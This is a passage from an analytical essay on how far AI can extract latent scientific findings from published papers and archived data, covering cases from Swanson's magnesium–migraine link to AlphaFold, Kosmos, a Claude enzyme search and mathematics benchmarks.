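1. Search MEDLINE, a database of medical papers, for titles about migraine (C).
2. Search it for titles about magnesium (A).
3. List the terms that occur in both sets of titles (B).
4. Have an expert keep the terms that suggest a real biological connection.
5. Test the resulting hypotheses, for example in a clinical trial.

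Swanson found eleven such connections. Trials of the hypothesis have had mixed results, though people often say they confirmed it. *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?*, an essay on the history of the field, cites a paper that measured magnesium in young patients' blood and saliva, which doesn't test whether magnesium works as a treatment. In 1996 Peikert and colleagues reported a trial with 81 patients, in which attacks became 42% less frequent with magnesium and 16% with a placebo. In the same year Pfaffenrath and colleagues found no benefit in a trial with 69 patients.

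### Why few discoveries followed

Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues, who all work on literature-based discovery, count roughly 25 specific hypotheses that the field has produced, from a handful of research groups. Experiments have confirmed some of them. By October 2021 the field had published 1,928 papers and other works, or about 77 for each hypothesis.

One reason is the number of false links. Suppose papers connect a disease with 100 processes in the body, and each process with 100 substances. That makes 10,000 paths from the disease to a substance, nearly all of them useless. Even if both links in a path are real, the substance may affect the process too weakly to help. ARROWSMITH, a program that Swanson wrote with Neil Smalheiser, is designed to shorten the list by ignoring several thousand common words, dropping terms based on how often they occur, and letting the user limit it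 to certain categories, such as dietary factors.

Swanson's own health also helped him choose his terms. He had Raynaud's syndrome and often had migraines. He was also a keen runner with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and he later proposed that endurance sport raises the risk of it. Critics quoted in *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?* therefore see the method as a way to gather evidence for a hunch. The findings are still real, and anyone could have found them in the literature, but Swanson's successes don't show how well the method works when nobody knows where to look.

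For decades, developers couldn't measure this either, because they mostly tested whether new programs could rediscover Swanson's findings. A program that ranks fish oil highly as a treatment for Raynaud's may still do badly on other problems.

Another difficulty is that the more surprising a hypothesis is, the less likely it is to be true, other things being equal. Smalheiser and colleagues give the example of dexamethasone, a steroid that helps Covid-19 patients. Similar steroids very likely help too, but researchers could guess that without a computer.

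The best-known success since Swanson came from the company BenevolentAI. In late January 2020 it used its database of facts extracted from papers to search for existing drugs that might treat Covid-19. According to Elicit, the company narrowed 378 candidates to six within two days and picked baricitinib, an arthritis drug. A trial found that patients given the drug recovered faster, and American regulators authorised emergency use that November. Because baricitinib was already on the market, this took years less than it would have for a new drug.

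More discoveries may have been made this way than are publicly known, because someone with a method that reliably found new drugs would earn more by patenting the drugs than by publishing the method.

### Strasser's case against mining papers

In 2020 a software developer named Strasser began building search tools for biomedical papers. One could find, for instance, every study that had used gene engineering in certain yeasts and raised the yield by at least 250%. A single search could return enough ideas for weeks of laboratory work. PhD students and postdocs liked the tools, but companies were only moderately interested. Strasser concluded in *The Business of Extracting Knowledge from Academic Publications* that extracting insights from papers has "negligible value in industry". The Allen Institute for AI, whose paper search engine has millions of users, told Strasser that it hadn't found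 much demand either.

Weak demand isn't strong evidence that papers contain few latent findings. Strasser points out that companies could hire postdocs in Hyderabad to extract facts from papers for $6,000 a year, so software that saved reading time was worth little to them. Most young biotech companies also couldn't test ideas faster than they could read about them, so they had little use for more hypotheses, even good ones.

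Strasser makes a more serious argument, estimating that scientists have written down only a vanishingly small part of what they need to know. DuPont once bought a patent for making artificial silk but couldn't get the process to work until it brought in the inventors. Chemists may also describe a new synthesis in as little detail as reviewers will accept, to keep a head start on the next one.

*Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington et al., 2021) describes a plan to repeat 193 experiments from 53 well-known cancer papers. The papers did not contain enough detail to design a repeat of any of the 193, so the team had to ask the original scientists. An AI system that has read every cancer paper would lack the same details.

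### How reliable the papers are

Errington and colleagues managed to repeat 50 of the experiments. The median effect was 85% smaller than in the original paper.

Missing results can mislead readers as much as wrong ones. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials* (Turner et al., 2008) compared 74 trials registered with American regulators with what had appeared in journals. The regulators judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36 trials, 22 went unpublished and 11 were published as positive. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) appeared positive, while the regulators had judged only 51% of all the trials positive.

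Errors also compound when a hypothesis depends on several papers. A hypothesis of Swanson's type needs two published links. If each link has a 50% chance of being true, and the errors are independent, there is a 25% chance that both are true. If each has a 90% chance, this rises to 81%. The number of latent findings that AI can extract from papers therefore depends heavily on how well it can tell which papers to trust.

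An AI system may propose a treatment that several laboratories have already tried without success. If those laboratories never published their results, the hypothesis would look new and well supported, no matter how many papers the system had read.

### Google's AI co-scientist

Newer systems use large language models, which can follow a paper's argument instead of counting words in its title. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system in which several AI agents generate competing hypotheses from papers and databases, criticise them, and compare them in a tournament. The agents then improve the best ones and repeat the process.

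The researchers asked the system for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia. Scientists chose candidates from its list, and these inhibited cancer cells in the laboratory. In another project, the system proposed drug targets, and drugs aimed at them reduced scarring in small lab-grown pieces of liver tissue. These are useful early results, but many drugs that work on cells fail in patients.

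The most famous test concerns cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that move between bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. They build a virus-like shell but lack the tail needed to enter a new cell. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had studied these elements for about ten years and had recently worked out how the elements spread to so many species, but had not published the answer. Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* explains that the team deliberately gave the system a question they had already studied.

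Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis was correct: the elements take tails from many different phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The BBC's *AI cracks superbug problem in two days that took scientists years* reported that only the team had this hypothesis and that they had not published it.

The full answer had not been published, but much of it was already in print. The team had given the system a 2023 paper of their own, which said that these elements take phage tails. They then thought an element could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. They later found that it could also pick up loose tails outside the cell, and Imperial College London's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections* says that some of these tails come from different phage species. The system may have found the answer because it did not apply a restriction that the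 scientists took for granted. Penadés has since said that everything was already published in separate pieces, and that the system put them together.

This makes it a good example of a latent finding, at least in the weak sense that existing papers made the hypothesis a good bet. But the comparison between two days and ten years is misleading. The ten years included the experiments that established the answer and the work behind the 2023 paper, without which the system would have had much less to work from. The scientists had also chosen a question they knew had an interesting answer.

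Penadés and colleagues also assessed the other four leading hypotheses, and they report in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that some of the five opened new lines of research in their laboratories. That may be better evidence of the system's usefulness, since nobody knew those answers beforehand.

### Robin and Kosmos

Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, reads papers and analyses new experiments. Its developers used it to look for treatments for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. According to Nature Asia (2026), Robin proposed targeting a process in retinal cells and identified drugs that nobody had suggested for the disease. The leading candidate was ripasudil, which doctors already use for glaucoma. Robin then suggested follow-up experiments, which pointed to a possible new drug target. Clinical Laboratory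 International reports that human analysts confirmed Robin's conclusions using the same raw data. The treatment still needs animal studies and clinical trials.

Robin needed the results of one round of experiments before it could suggest the next, so published papers alone were not enough. It used language models from early 2025, and the better models released since then wouldn't have removed the need for experiments.

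There is a numerical estimate of accuracy for Kosmos, a later system from a company that grew out of FutureHouse. Mitchener and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, describe runs of up to 12 hours in which the system reads about 1,500 papers and writes about 42,000 lines of code to analyse a dataset. Independent scientists checked 102 statements from its reports and found 79% of them accurate. The results differed by type of statement:

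| Type of statement | Share accurate |
|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 86% |
| Claims about the literature | 82% |
| Interpretations that combine the two | 58% |

Latent findings are most likely to be among Kosmos's interpretations, about two in five of which were wrong. The interpretations can still be useful if they are quick to check. If each check takes a day, a scientist can expect a correct interpretation roughly every two days, though it won't always be new or important. But the same error rate is a serious obstacle if each check takes a year in a laboratory.

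Mitchener and colleagues highlight seven discoveries by Kosmos. Three matched results that other scientists had reached but Kosmos had not seen, and four were new.

These systems answer part of Strasser's case. Strasser's tool for checking claims against the literature didn't work reliably, but an AI system now gets about four in five such claims right. Language models can also state a hypothesis with its reasons and conditions, so a scientist no longer has to make sense of a ranked list of terms. But these systems can't recover what nobody wrote down. According to Clinical Laboratory International, the developers of both Robin and the co-scientist want better access to negative and unpublished results.

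### Finding answers that somebody already had

AI is also good at finding published results that later researchers missed. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists more than a thousand problems posed by Paul Erdős. On the website, "open" means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of the open problems. Bloom called this a dramatic misrepresentation, because GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing papers.

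Feng and colleagues (2026) searched more systematically in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. They went through 700 problems listed as open and found published solutions to eight, or just over 1%. Their AI system also produced five solutions that seemed to be new.

A published solution isn't strictly a latent finding, since its author had already drawn the conclusion, but it may be just as useful to people who had never heard of it. The 1% figure can't be applied to other fields, because mathematicians had already paid unusual attention to these problems and because a published proof settles a question much more definitely than a typical medical paper does.

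Systematic reviews do a similar job in medicine. Reviewers look for every study on a question, discard the unsuitable ones and combine the results, which often takes a team more than a year. In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, Cao and colleagues (2025) used AI to repeat and update 12 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation known for careful work. They finished in two days and estimate that people would have needed about 12 years of working time. The system typically found two suitable studies per review that the original reviewers had probably missed. In two reviews a result became statistically significant, and in one a result stopped being significant.

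In three of 12 reviews, a more complete reading of existing studies changed a conclusion about statistical significance. Such findings are less exciting than Swanson's but may be more dependable, because they combine several studies of the same question, whereas a chain of separate claims fails if any one of them is false. A more complete reading can't correct for unpublished trials, and a result that has just crossed the threshold for significance may reflect only a small change in the evidence.

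### Whether papers predict later findings

Researchers can also test a system by giving it only papers from before a certain date and checking what happened afterwards. Tshitoyan and colleagues (2019) did this with 3.3 million abstracts about materials, as *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?* describes. Their program turned each word, including chemical formulas, into a list of 200 numbers, based on which words tend to occur near it. For two words with lists $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$, the similarity is

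$$\frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{|\mathbf{u}|\,|\mathbf{v}|}$$

which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The program ranked materials by their similarity to the word "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn heat into electricity. A material could rank highly without ever having appeared near that word, because it appeared near the same words as known thermoelectrics. This is close to Swanson's method, with the shared words as B.

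Tshitoyan and colleagues repeated the ranking with cutoff years from 2001 to 2018. A material in the top 50 was eight times as likely as a randomly chosen one to be studied as a thermoelectric within five years, but only three times as likely as a material with a suitable electronic structure. Simply filtering for electronic structure would therefore have provided much of the benefit. Later measurements showed that three of the top five materials in the 2009 ranking had good thermoelectric properties.

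The test mainly shows that old abstracts help predict what scientists will study next. Scientists might have studied those materials anyway, in which case the program would have saved some time but not revealed anything people would have missed. Elicit notes that the method has produced few discoveries when applied to the present.

*GIANTS* (He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can predict a paper's main idea from two earlier papers that it builds on. For example, a model might receive one paper on neural networks that recognise promising moves and another on learning by self-play, and have to suggest combining them to play Go. Another model scored each answer from 1 to 10 for how similar it was to the real idea.

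Gemini 3 Pro, a large commercial model, scored about the same as a small open model, which averaged 4.75. An answer with that score is usually on the right topic but misses the main contribution. He-Yueya and colleagues then trained the small model to score higher, using only papers about language processing. After training, it scored about a third higher than Gemini, even in fields such as physics and economics.

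The test probably makes prediction look easier than it is. The later papers date from after July 2023, but the underlying models' training data includes text from after that date, so it may include some of the answers. A program also used each later paper to choose the pair of earlier papers. A model looking for a latent finding would have to search quadrillions of possible pairs without that help.

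### Whether AI looks in new places

In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) tested how widely AI systems search for research ideas. They used five ways of organising AI agents and five language models to generate 219,655 ideas in 12 fields. Each attempt started from five related papers and an instruction to produce novel ideas, and most of the systems could look up other papers.

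AI-generated ideas were more alike than human papers in the same research area, with an average distance in meaning of 0.554 compared with 0.599. They were also closer to the starting papers than later human work was, at 0.322 compared with 0.410. About 90% of the AI ideas introduced a method that the starting papers lacked, but only 10.5% addressed a new question.

This suggests that AI systems will extract many latent findings from well-studied areas first and find unusual connections later, as the sudden-release view requires.

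This result should be treated with caution. Four of the five models were small, and the fifth, GPT-5.4, is no longer among the best. Human papers in the areas of GPT-5.4's ideas were cited about as often as the later human work, although its ideas were also less varied. The starting papers came from a single research area, so the experiment didn't test whether AI could connect subjects as far apart as magnesium and migraine. The human researchers could also make new observations, which may have led them to topics that nobody could have reached by reading. Mathematics was the only field in which AI ideas were not more concentrated than human ones, perhaps because mathematicians don't depend on new observations in the same way.

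### How fast AI is using up the literature

Nobody has measured the rate of such findings, but a crude count is possible. From 1986 to 2021, the main groups in literature-based discovery published about 25 hypotheses, or 0.7 a year. In 2025 and 2026, the developers of the AI systems co-scientist, Robin and Kosmos reported about seven new findings, not counting those that matched other people's unpublished work. That is about 3.5 a year, five times the earlier rate.

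The true rate is surely higher, since this count leaves out other systems, private work by drug companies, and scientists who got an idea from a chatbot and didn't mention it. But several of the seven also relied on stored or new data, and none has led to an approved treatment. If the literature contained 10,000 latent findings, uncovering 3.5 a year would hardly reduce the number left. Even at a hundred times that rate, AI would need almost 30 years to uncover them all. The gradual-use view is right that AI has begun uncovering these findings well before superintelligence, but these figures give no reason to think it is close to finished.

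Validation is now the bottleneck, as Tao and Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) both point out. Suppose one in 1,000 of Tang and Yang's ideas is true and useful. Their collection would then contain about 220 such ideas, but a laboratory that tested 100 randomly chosen ideas a year would find only one every ten years on average. If a better AI system picked the ideas and one in ten succeeded, the laboratory would find ten a year. Science could therefore gain suddenly from hypotheses that weaker systems had already written down, if a later system were much better at telling which are true.

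## What has been found by re-analysing stored data

An analyst with stored measurements can often run a first test of a hypothesis immediately, whereas a system that has only papers can propose one but usually needs somebody else to test it. The most successful use of stored data so far is AlphaFold, which learned to predict the shapes of proteins by training on structures that biologists had been depositing in a public archive since 1971.

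### How AlphaFold used old data

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. By 2020 the Protein Data Bank, an archive of protein structures, held about 170,000 of them. At a commonly quoted $100,000 each, replacing them would cost about $17 billion.

A protein's sequence, the order of its amino acids, is much cheaper to find than its shape, so biologists have billions of sequences. These contain indirect evidence about shape. For example, two amino acids with opposite charges may be far apart on the chain but touch in the folded protein. If a mutation reverses one charge, the protein may work badly until another mutation reverses the other. Over millions of years, the two positions therefore tend to change together.

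An analyst finds such pairs by lining up versions of the same protein from thousands of species. If half the species have a positive charge at position A and a negative one at position B, and the other half have the reverse, the charge at one position determines the charge at the other. The mutual information between the two positions is then one bit, compared with zero for positions that vary independently.

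Biologists tried this in 1994 with modest success. One problem was that if A touches B and B touches C, A and C also vary together. With a correlation of 0.8 for each touching pair, A and C would have a correlation of $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$ without being in contact. Around 2010 several groups dealt with this by checking whether A and C still vary together once B is taken into account. In a simple version, that means calculating

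$$\frac{r_{AC} - r_{AB}\,r_{BC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AB}^2)(1-r_{BC}^2)}} = \frac{0.64 - 0.8\times0.8}{0.36} = 0$$

Statisticians had known this formula for about a century, so part of the problem was that biologists weren't using the right analysis. They also needed far more sequences than they had in 1994.

The first AlphaFold used a neural network to estimate the distances between pairs of amino acids, and a separate procedure then searched for a protein shape that fitted those distances. AlphaFold 2 predicted the shape with a single network, which repeatedly revised its estimate and gave the position of every atom.

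### Whether the scores show a sudden release

The field has an unusually good record of its own progress. Since 1994 a contest called CASP has asked teams every two years to predict structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published. Channing and Ghosh (2025), in *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*, give CASP much of the credit for AlphaFold, because it gave a whole research community one clear problem and a consistent way of scoring it. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the percentage of amino acids in the right place, averaged over four levels of strictness. On the hardest targets, the best team's median scores were approximately:

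| Year | Best team | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | A university group | 40 |
| 2018 | AlphaFold | 59 |
| 2020 | AlphaFold 2 | 87 |

In the decade before 2016 the best score had mostly stayed between 30 and 40. If the old trend was about one point a year, the gain in 2018 equalled 19 years of progress by AI Impacts' measure, and the gain in 2020 another 28. But continuing the 2016 to 2018 trend would have meant 19 more points by 2020, so the actual gain of 28 was about three years of progress in two, which is hardly a discontinuity. Two contests are weak evidence of a trend, so the older trend seems the better baseline. Even against that baseline, the progress came in two large steps, with a useful system in between.

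The jump in the number of available protein structures was clearer. In July 2022, DeepMind released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, over a thousand times as many as laboratories had solved in fifty years. Within this field, the increase looks much like the burst that supporters of the sudden-release view expect across science as a whole.

David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington heard DeepMind outline its method in late 2020 and published RoseTTAFold, a program almost as accurate as DeepMind's, in July 2021. If DeepMind had never entered the contest, another group would probably have achieved the same result some years later.

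### Method, computing power or more sequences

AlphaFold and AlphaFold 2 learned from nearly the same structures, so most of the gain between 2018 and 2020 must have come from the method. Ahdritz and colleagues rebuilt AlphaFold 2 as an open program called OpenFold. They found that, early in training, it was almost as accurate with about 10,000 protein chains, under a tenth of the usual number, as with the full set. The Protein Data Bank passed 10,000 structures around 1999, so a shortage of known structures may not have been the main obstacle in the two decades before AlphaFold 2.

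Sequences mattered more to AlphaFold 2. Jumper and colleagues, who built it, reported in 2021 that its accuracy fell sharply for proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives. When they tested it without two databases that consist largely of DNA from soil, seawater and other environments, most of it sequenced since the mid-2000s, the average score dropped by 6.1 points, and the scores for a few proteins dropped by more than 20. Training took the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics chips running for a few weeks, which was cheap in 2020 but far beyond the budget of any biology department in 1999.

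AlphaFold depended on cheaper computers and on sequences that biologists kept adding to the archive after the 1990s for other reasons. The evidence became sufficient at some unknown point before anyone had a method that could use it, so it is hard to say how long the finding was latent. Ten years is a reasonable guess for many proteins, and much less for those whose relatives came from recent environmental samples.

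### What AlphaFold changed in drug development

A drug usually works by binding to a protein, so chemists like to know the protein's shape before they design the drug. In 2023 scientists from Insilico Medicine and several universities reported using AlphaFold's prediction for CDK20, a possible target in liver cancer with no known structure, to look for molecules that bind to it. They made only seven candidates and found one that binds within 30 days of starting. Lyu and colleagues (2024) searched huge libraries of molecules by computer for ones that would bind to either of two receptors. About the same proportion of the molecules they tested did bind, whether the search used predicted shapes or ones determined by experiment.

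The predictions are less useful where the stored data are thin. *Scaling Science* (Ding, 2026) gives the example of antibodies, whose most variable loops are rare in the training data and hard to predict. Many stored antibody sequences also lack a record of what the antibody binds to or how strongly. Protein designers use AlphaFold to screen candidates, but a substantial share of the designs that pass do not work. Designers find out which ones fail by making them, which produces new data.

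The number of new medicines has so far stayed on trend, with American regulators approving 53 new drugs in 2020 and 50 in 2024. The jump in known protein structures did not quickly lead to a jump in new medicines, but AlphaFold could still have a larger effect, since a drug typically takes ten years or more to develop. Channing and Ghosh cite Insilico's lung drug ISM001-055 as the first fully AI-designed drug with positive results in a phase II trial, and the company announced the start of a phase III trial in September 2026. But Insilico chose that molecule before DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 to the public.

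### AutoDiscovery and cancer data

With AlphaFold, everyone knew the question in advance. AutoDiscovery, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, chooses its own questions about a dataset by looking for surprises. Agarwal and colleagues described the method in 2025. A language model proposes a hypothesis and estimates how likely it is to be true. It then writes and runs code to test the hypothesis on the data, and estimates the probability again. If the estimate moves from $p$ to $q$, a simplified version of the score is

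$$\text{surprise} = q\log_2\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log_2\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

A hypothesis whose estimated probability rises from 20% to 90% scores 1.65 bits, while one that rises from 90% to 95% scores 0.02. The program proposes follow-ups to its earlier hypotheses, mostly pursuing lines of inquiry that have already produced surprises but sometimes returning to neglected ones. On 21 datasets, it found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search methods with the same budget. Human experts also found about two-thirds of its discoveries surprising.

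Surprising results are worth investigating, but surprise is poor evidence that they are true. Suppose each test has 80% power and a 5% false positive rate. A significant result is about 94% likely to be true if the hypothesis had a 50% chance of being true before the test, but only 46% likely if it had a 5% chance. A program that selects for surprising results will therefore accumulate false positives unless someone checks its findings on other data. It may also rate a result as surprising because its language model lacks something that specialists already know.

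*Revealing What Was Missed*, by Paulson, Stanton and Reitz, describes using the tool on breast cancer and melanoma records from The Cancer Genome Atlas. This public archive cost about $1 billion and includes clinical and molecular data on more than 1,000 breast cancers and about 500 melanomas. The atlas project published its main analyses of these two cancers in 2012 and 2015, so the data are over ten years old.

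AutoDiscovery reproduced established results, such as the higher frequency of BRAF mutations in younger melanoma patients, and rated them as unsurprising. Paulson and colleagues take this as evidence that the tool is reliable. It does show that the code worked on these questions, but a language model trained on the cancer literature would predict those results, so the test is weak evidence of how the tool handles new ones.

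The new leads include associations between melanoma and the immune cells that enter a tumour, and several factors linked to the spread of breast cancer to the lymph nodes. The lymph node results could affect how surgeons treat early cancers. Paulson and colleagues are still validating the melanoma associations and trying to remove redundant hypotheses, so these are candidates for latent findings. Researchers have also written thousands of papers using the atlas, and some may have seen the same patterns without pursuing them.

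### The Claude enzyme search

The most disputed recent case comes from DNA databases. In September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that its AI model had found a previously unknown enzyme system in phages, with only high-level direction from scientists.

Biologists usually search these databases with programs that look for relatives of a known system and sort them by features chosen in advance. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues point out that such programs miss unusual features that nobody thought to include. A human expert might notice them, but can't look through billions of sequences.

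Anthropic's scientists asked a team of Claude agents to find new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Constantin (2026) describes the search in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*. The search covered 1.9 billion clusters of proteins and took 21.5 hours and 949 agent sessions. The agents collected about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins, and sent 19 reports to human reviewers.

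One agent found a repeating pattern in the raw DNA sequence beside the gene for an unusual enzyme. It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before writing its report. The system it found has an enzyme, a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. The row resembles the one in CRISPR, where repeats separate the guides that direct the enzyme to its target.

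Anthropic's scientists confirmed in the laboratory that the virus copies the row into separate short RNAs. They also checked published measurements from a *Staphylococcus* phage, in which these RNAs made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. So both the discovery and some of its confirmation came from old data. But nobody has shown that the enzyme is active, and nobody knows what the system does for the virus.

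Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes since 2022 but had not published. They had known about the repeats for more than a year, according to a New York Times story summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026). They had also shared unpublished material with Claude, and Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on it. Anthropic replied that it had not trained this Claude on any users' conversations and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told the Times that "many of us know about these systems."

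Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that Mestre later told CNN the two results were "essentially the same finding". Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, but thought it more plausible that human knowledge had guided the search more than the company implied. This has some support, since four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists and people directed the analysis after the initial search. Peter Yoon, the first author, had earlier searched databases of predicted protein shapes for ancient relatives of the CRISPR enzyme Cas13, according to the Innovative Genomics Institute. AlphaFold's output has therefore itself become stored data in which people find things.

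If Mestre is right, the agents found in a day what specialists had taken up to three years to notice, though the specialists weren't looking for this pattern full-time and didn't have the brief Anthropic wrote. The gain to science is smaller than this suggests, because the Copenhagen team would presumably have published before long. Claude may have brought the finding forward by a year or two. The databases double in size every four years, so about half of their contents are less than four years old, and the finding had not gone unnoticed in them for decades.

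Other researchers were searching the same kind of data with more conventional methods. *Large-scale genomic analysis of jumbo phages* assembled 10,754 genomes of the unusually large phages in which Claude's system occurs. *Closest relatives of poxviruses prevail in human and animal guts worldwide* (Gaïa, Guyet and colleagues, 2026) searched 85,123 sets of DNA from mixed samples and found a new group of viruses, probably a new order. With this many people at work, someone will probably find the most obvious patterns in an archive before a superintelligence arrives.

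Some biologists object to calling the result a discovery. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review report about a widely shared post, which argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part and that the real discovery is working out what the system does. CRISPR's history supports this, since biologists knew about its repeats for decades before they could edit genes with it. In this case, existing data strongly support the claim that the repeats exist, but so far give little help in understanding what they are for.

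### An old telescope archive

For most of the past two decades, more papers based on the Hubble Space Telescope have come from archived observations than from the teams that originally requested the data. This is one of the few base rates available for re-analysis, though it counts papers, many of which report small results. Astronomers also have unusually good archives. Hubble's data normally become public within a year, already calibrated and in a standard format, so the rate in most other fields is probably much lower.

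In 2025 David O'Ryan and Pablo Gómez of the European Space Agency used a program called AnomalyMatch to search about 100 million small images from the Hubble archive for unusual objects, and found many that people had missed. The program learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, and an expert corrects it as it goes. It searched the whole archive in two to three days. The new finds included 417 merging or interacting galaxies and 86 possible gravitational lenses, which are galaxies massive enough to bend the light of objects behind them.

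Hubble's oldest images date from the early 1990s. The program continued a search begun by volunteers, who had already found 198 new lens candidates in Hubble images. O'Ryan and Gómez checked the program's finds by eye. That is usually enough to recognise two merging galaxies, but confirming a lens often requires new observations to measure each object's distance.

All these objects belong to known types. A more important discovery came from recordings that the Parkes radio telescope in Australia made in 2001. Astronomers had searched them for pulsars, which send out regular pulses. When Duncan Lorimer and colleagues looked for single pulses instead, they found one that lasted less than five milliseconds and seemed to come from far outside our galaxy. In 2007 they reported it as a possible new kind of event, now called a fast radio burst.

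Many astronomers doubted that the burst was real, especially after the Parkes telescope picked up similar signals that clearly came from Earth. In 2015 a team traced those signals to people opening a microwave oven before it had finished. By then other astronomers had recorded more bursts, which convinced most of the field that the original was real. It had been in the stored data for six years, and finding it took a new question. But no analysis of that one pulse could have shown how common such bursts are or where they come from.

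### The mass of the W boson

Particle physicists also return to old data, partly because building a new collider is so expensive. The CDF experiment near Chicago recorded collisions until 2011. In 2022 its physicists used about 4.2 million of them to measure the mass of the W boson, a particle that carries one of the fundamental forces. The collisions were between 11 and 20 years old. They found a mass of 80,433.5 ± 9.4 MeV (the unit physicists use for such masses), whereas the accepted theory predicted about 80,357 ± 6. The gap, measured in standard errors, was

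$$\frac{80{,}433.5 - 80{,}357}{\sqrt{9.4^2 + 6^2}} \approx 6.9$$

Chance alone would almost never produce a gap that large, so either the theory was wrong or the analysis contained an error nobody had spotted. If the result had been correct, it would have been among the most important in physics for decades and come entirely from stored data.

In 2024 the CMS experiment at the Large Hadron Collider reported a value of 80,360.2 ± 9.9 MeV for the same mass, almost exactly what the theory predicts. That is more than five standard errors from the CDF value, so at least one of the two teams has probably made a mistake. Most physicists suspect CDF, but nobody has identified the mistake. The CDF collider no longer exists, so its physicists can't check by taking more data with the same equipment. Even when old measurements are extremely precise, an analyst can be unable to tell a discovery from a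 fault in the apparatus.

### What keeps data out of reach

All these cases used data that somebody had already organised. Most data are in a worse state, and a better AI system could help more with some of the obstacles to using them than with others.

Missing context is the hardest problem to fix. Ding notes that if a chemist saves only the final yield of a reaction, nobody can later work out from it how fast the reaction went, whereas a record of the whole reaction could show both. Physicists who re-analysed data from the JADE experiment, which ran in Hamburg from 1979 to 1986, first had to recover its old software and calibration records, because the tapes would have been nearly useless without the calibration. They could then measure the strong nuclear force at energies for which there were few other data.

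Scientists also leave out failures. In one study that Ding cites, a model was trained on a laboratory's old records of attempts to grow crystals, including the failed ones. The conditions it recommended worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for those chosen by experienced chemists, which is half the failure rate. Most laboratories never release such records. Those that do may wait until a paper is ready, while others repeat the same failed experiments.

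When the records do survive, re-analysing them can lead to discoveries. Ding describes how Kozlov and colleagues used machine learning to search about 22,000 old records from mass spectrometers, instruments that identify molecules by weighing them. They looked for reactions that the original chemists had overlooked, and confirmed some with new experiments.

Incompatible formats are an easier problem to solve. Channing and Ghosh complain that researchers hoard data in proprietary formats, that funders don't insist on common standards, and that nobody gets a job or promotion for tidying datasets. AI can do much of this tidying, but it needs reliable tools. When Luebbert and colleagues asked several AI agents to retrieve sequences from a public database of viruses, even the best were not accurate enough to build a dataset from. Giving the agents an ordinary program designed for the task raised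 accuracy to nearly 100%, without any advance in AI.

Privacy concerns restrict access to much of the most valuable medical data. In 2008 geneticists showed that anyone with a person's DNA profile can work out whether that person took part in a study, even from statistics that combine hundreds of participants. The US National Institutes of Health responded by taking such statistics off its public website. This is a problem for the sudden-release view, because a system that is better at drawing inferences from old records will also be better at identifying the people in them. As AI improves, hospitals and governments may have reason to close archives that are open now.

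Drug companies hold many protein structures that they have never published, and some have found a partial way to train AI on them without sharing them. In 2025 several companies, including AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson, began a project to improve an open successor to AlphaFold by sending the model to each company's data, so that the structures never leave the company. If this works, AI will learn from private archives gradually, as their owners agree to take part, and outsiders may get better predictions without access to the data behind them.

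## Mathematics, software flaws and AI research: fields that need no laboratory

In mathematics, software security and much of AI research, people can check a new result on a computer, often within hours. These fields show how fast results can come when existing material is enough. They are a favourable case for the sudden-release view but only weak evidence about experimental data, because theorems and program code have no measurement errors or unrecorded conditions.

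### Scores on a mathematics test

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes a test of 50 research-level problems that can take specialists weeks to solve. When the test came out in July 2025, the best AI system scored about 5%. Fourteen months later the score was close to 100%:

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best at launch | about 5% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% |
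| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% (revised test) |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% (revised test) |

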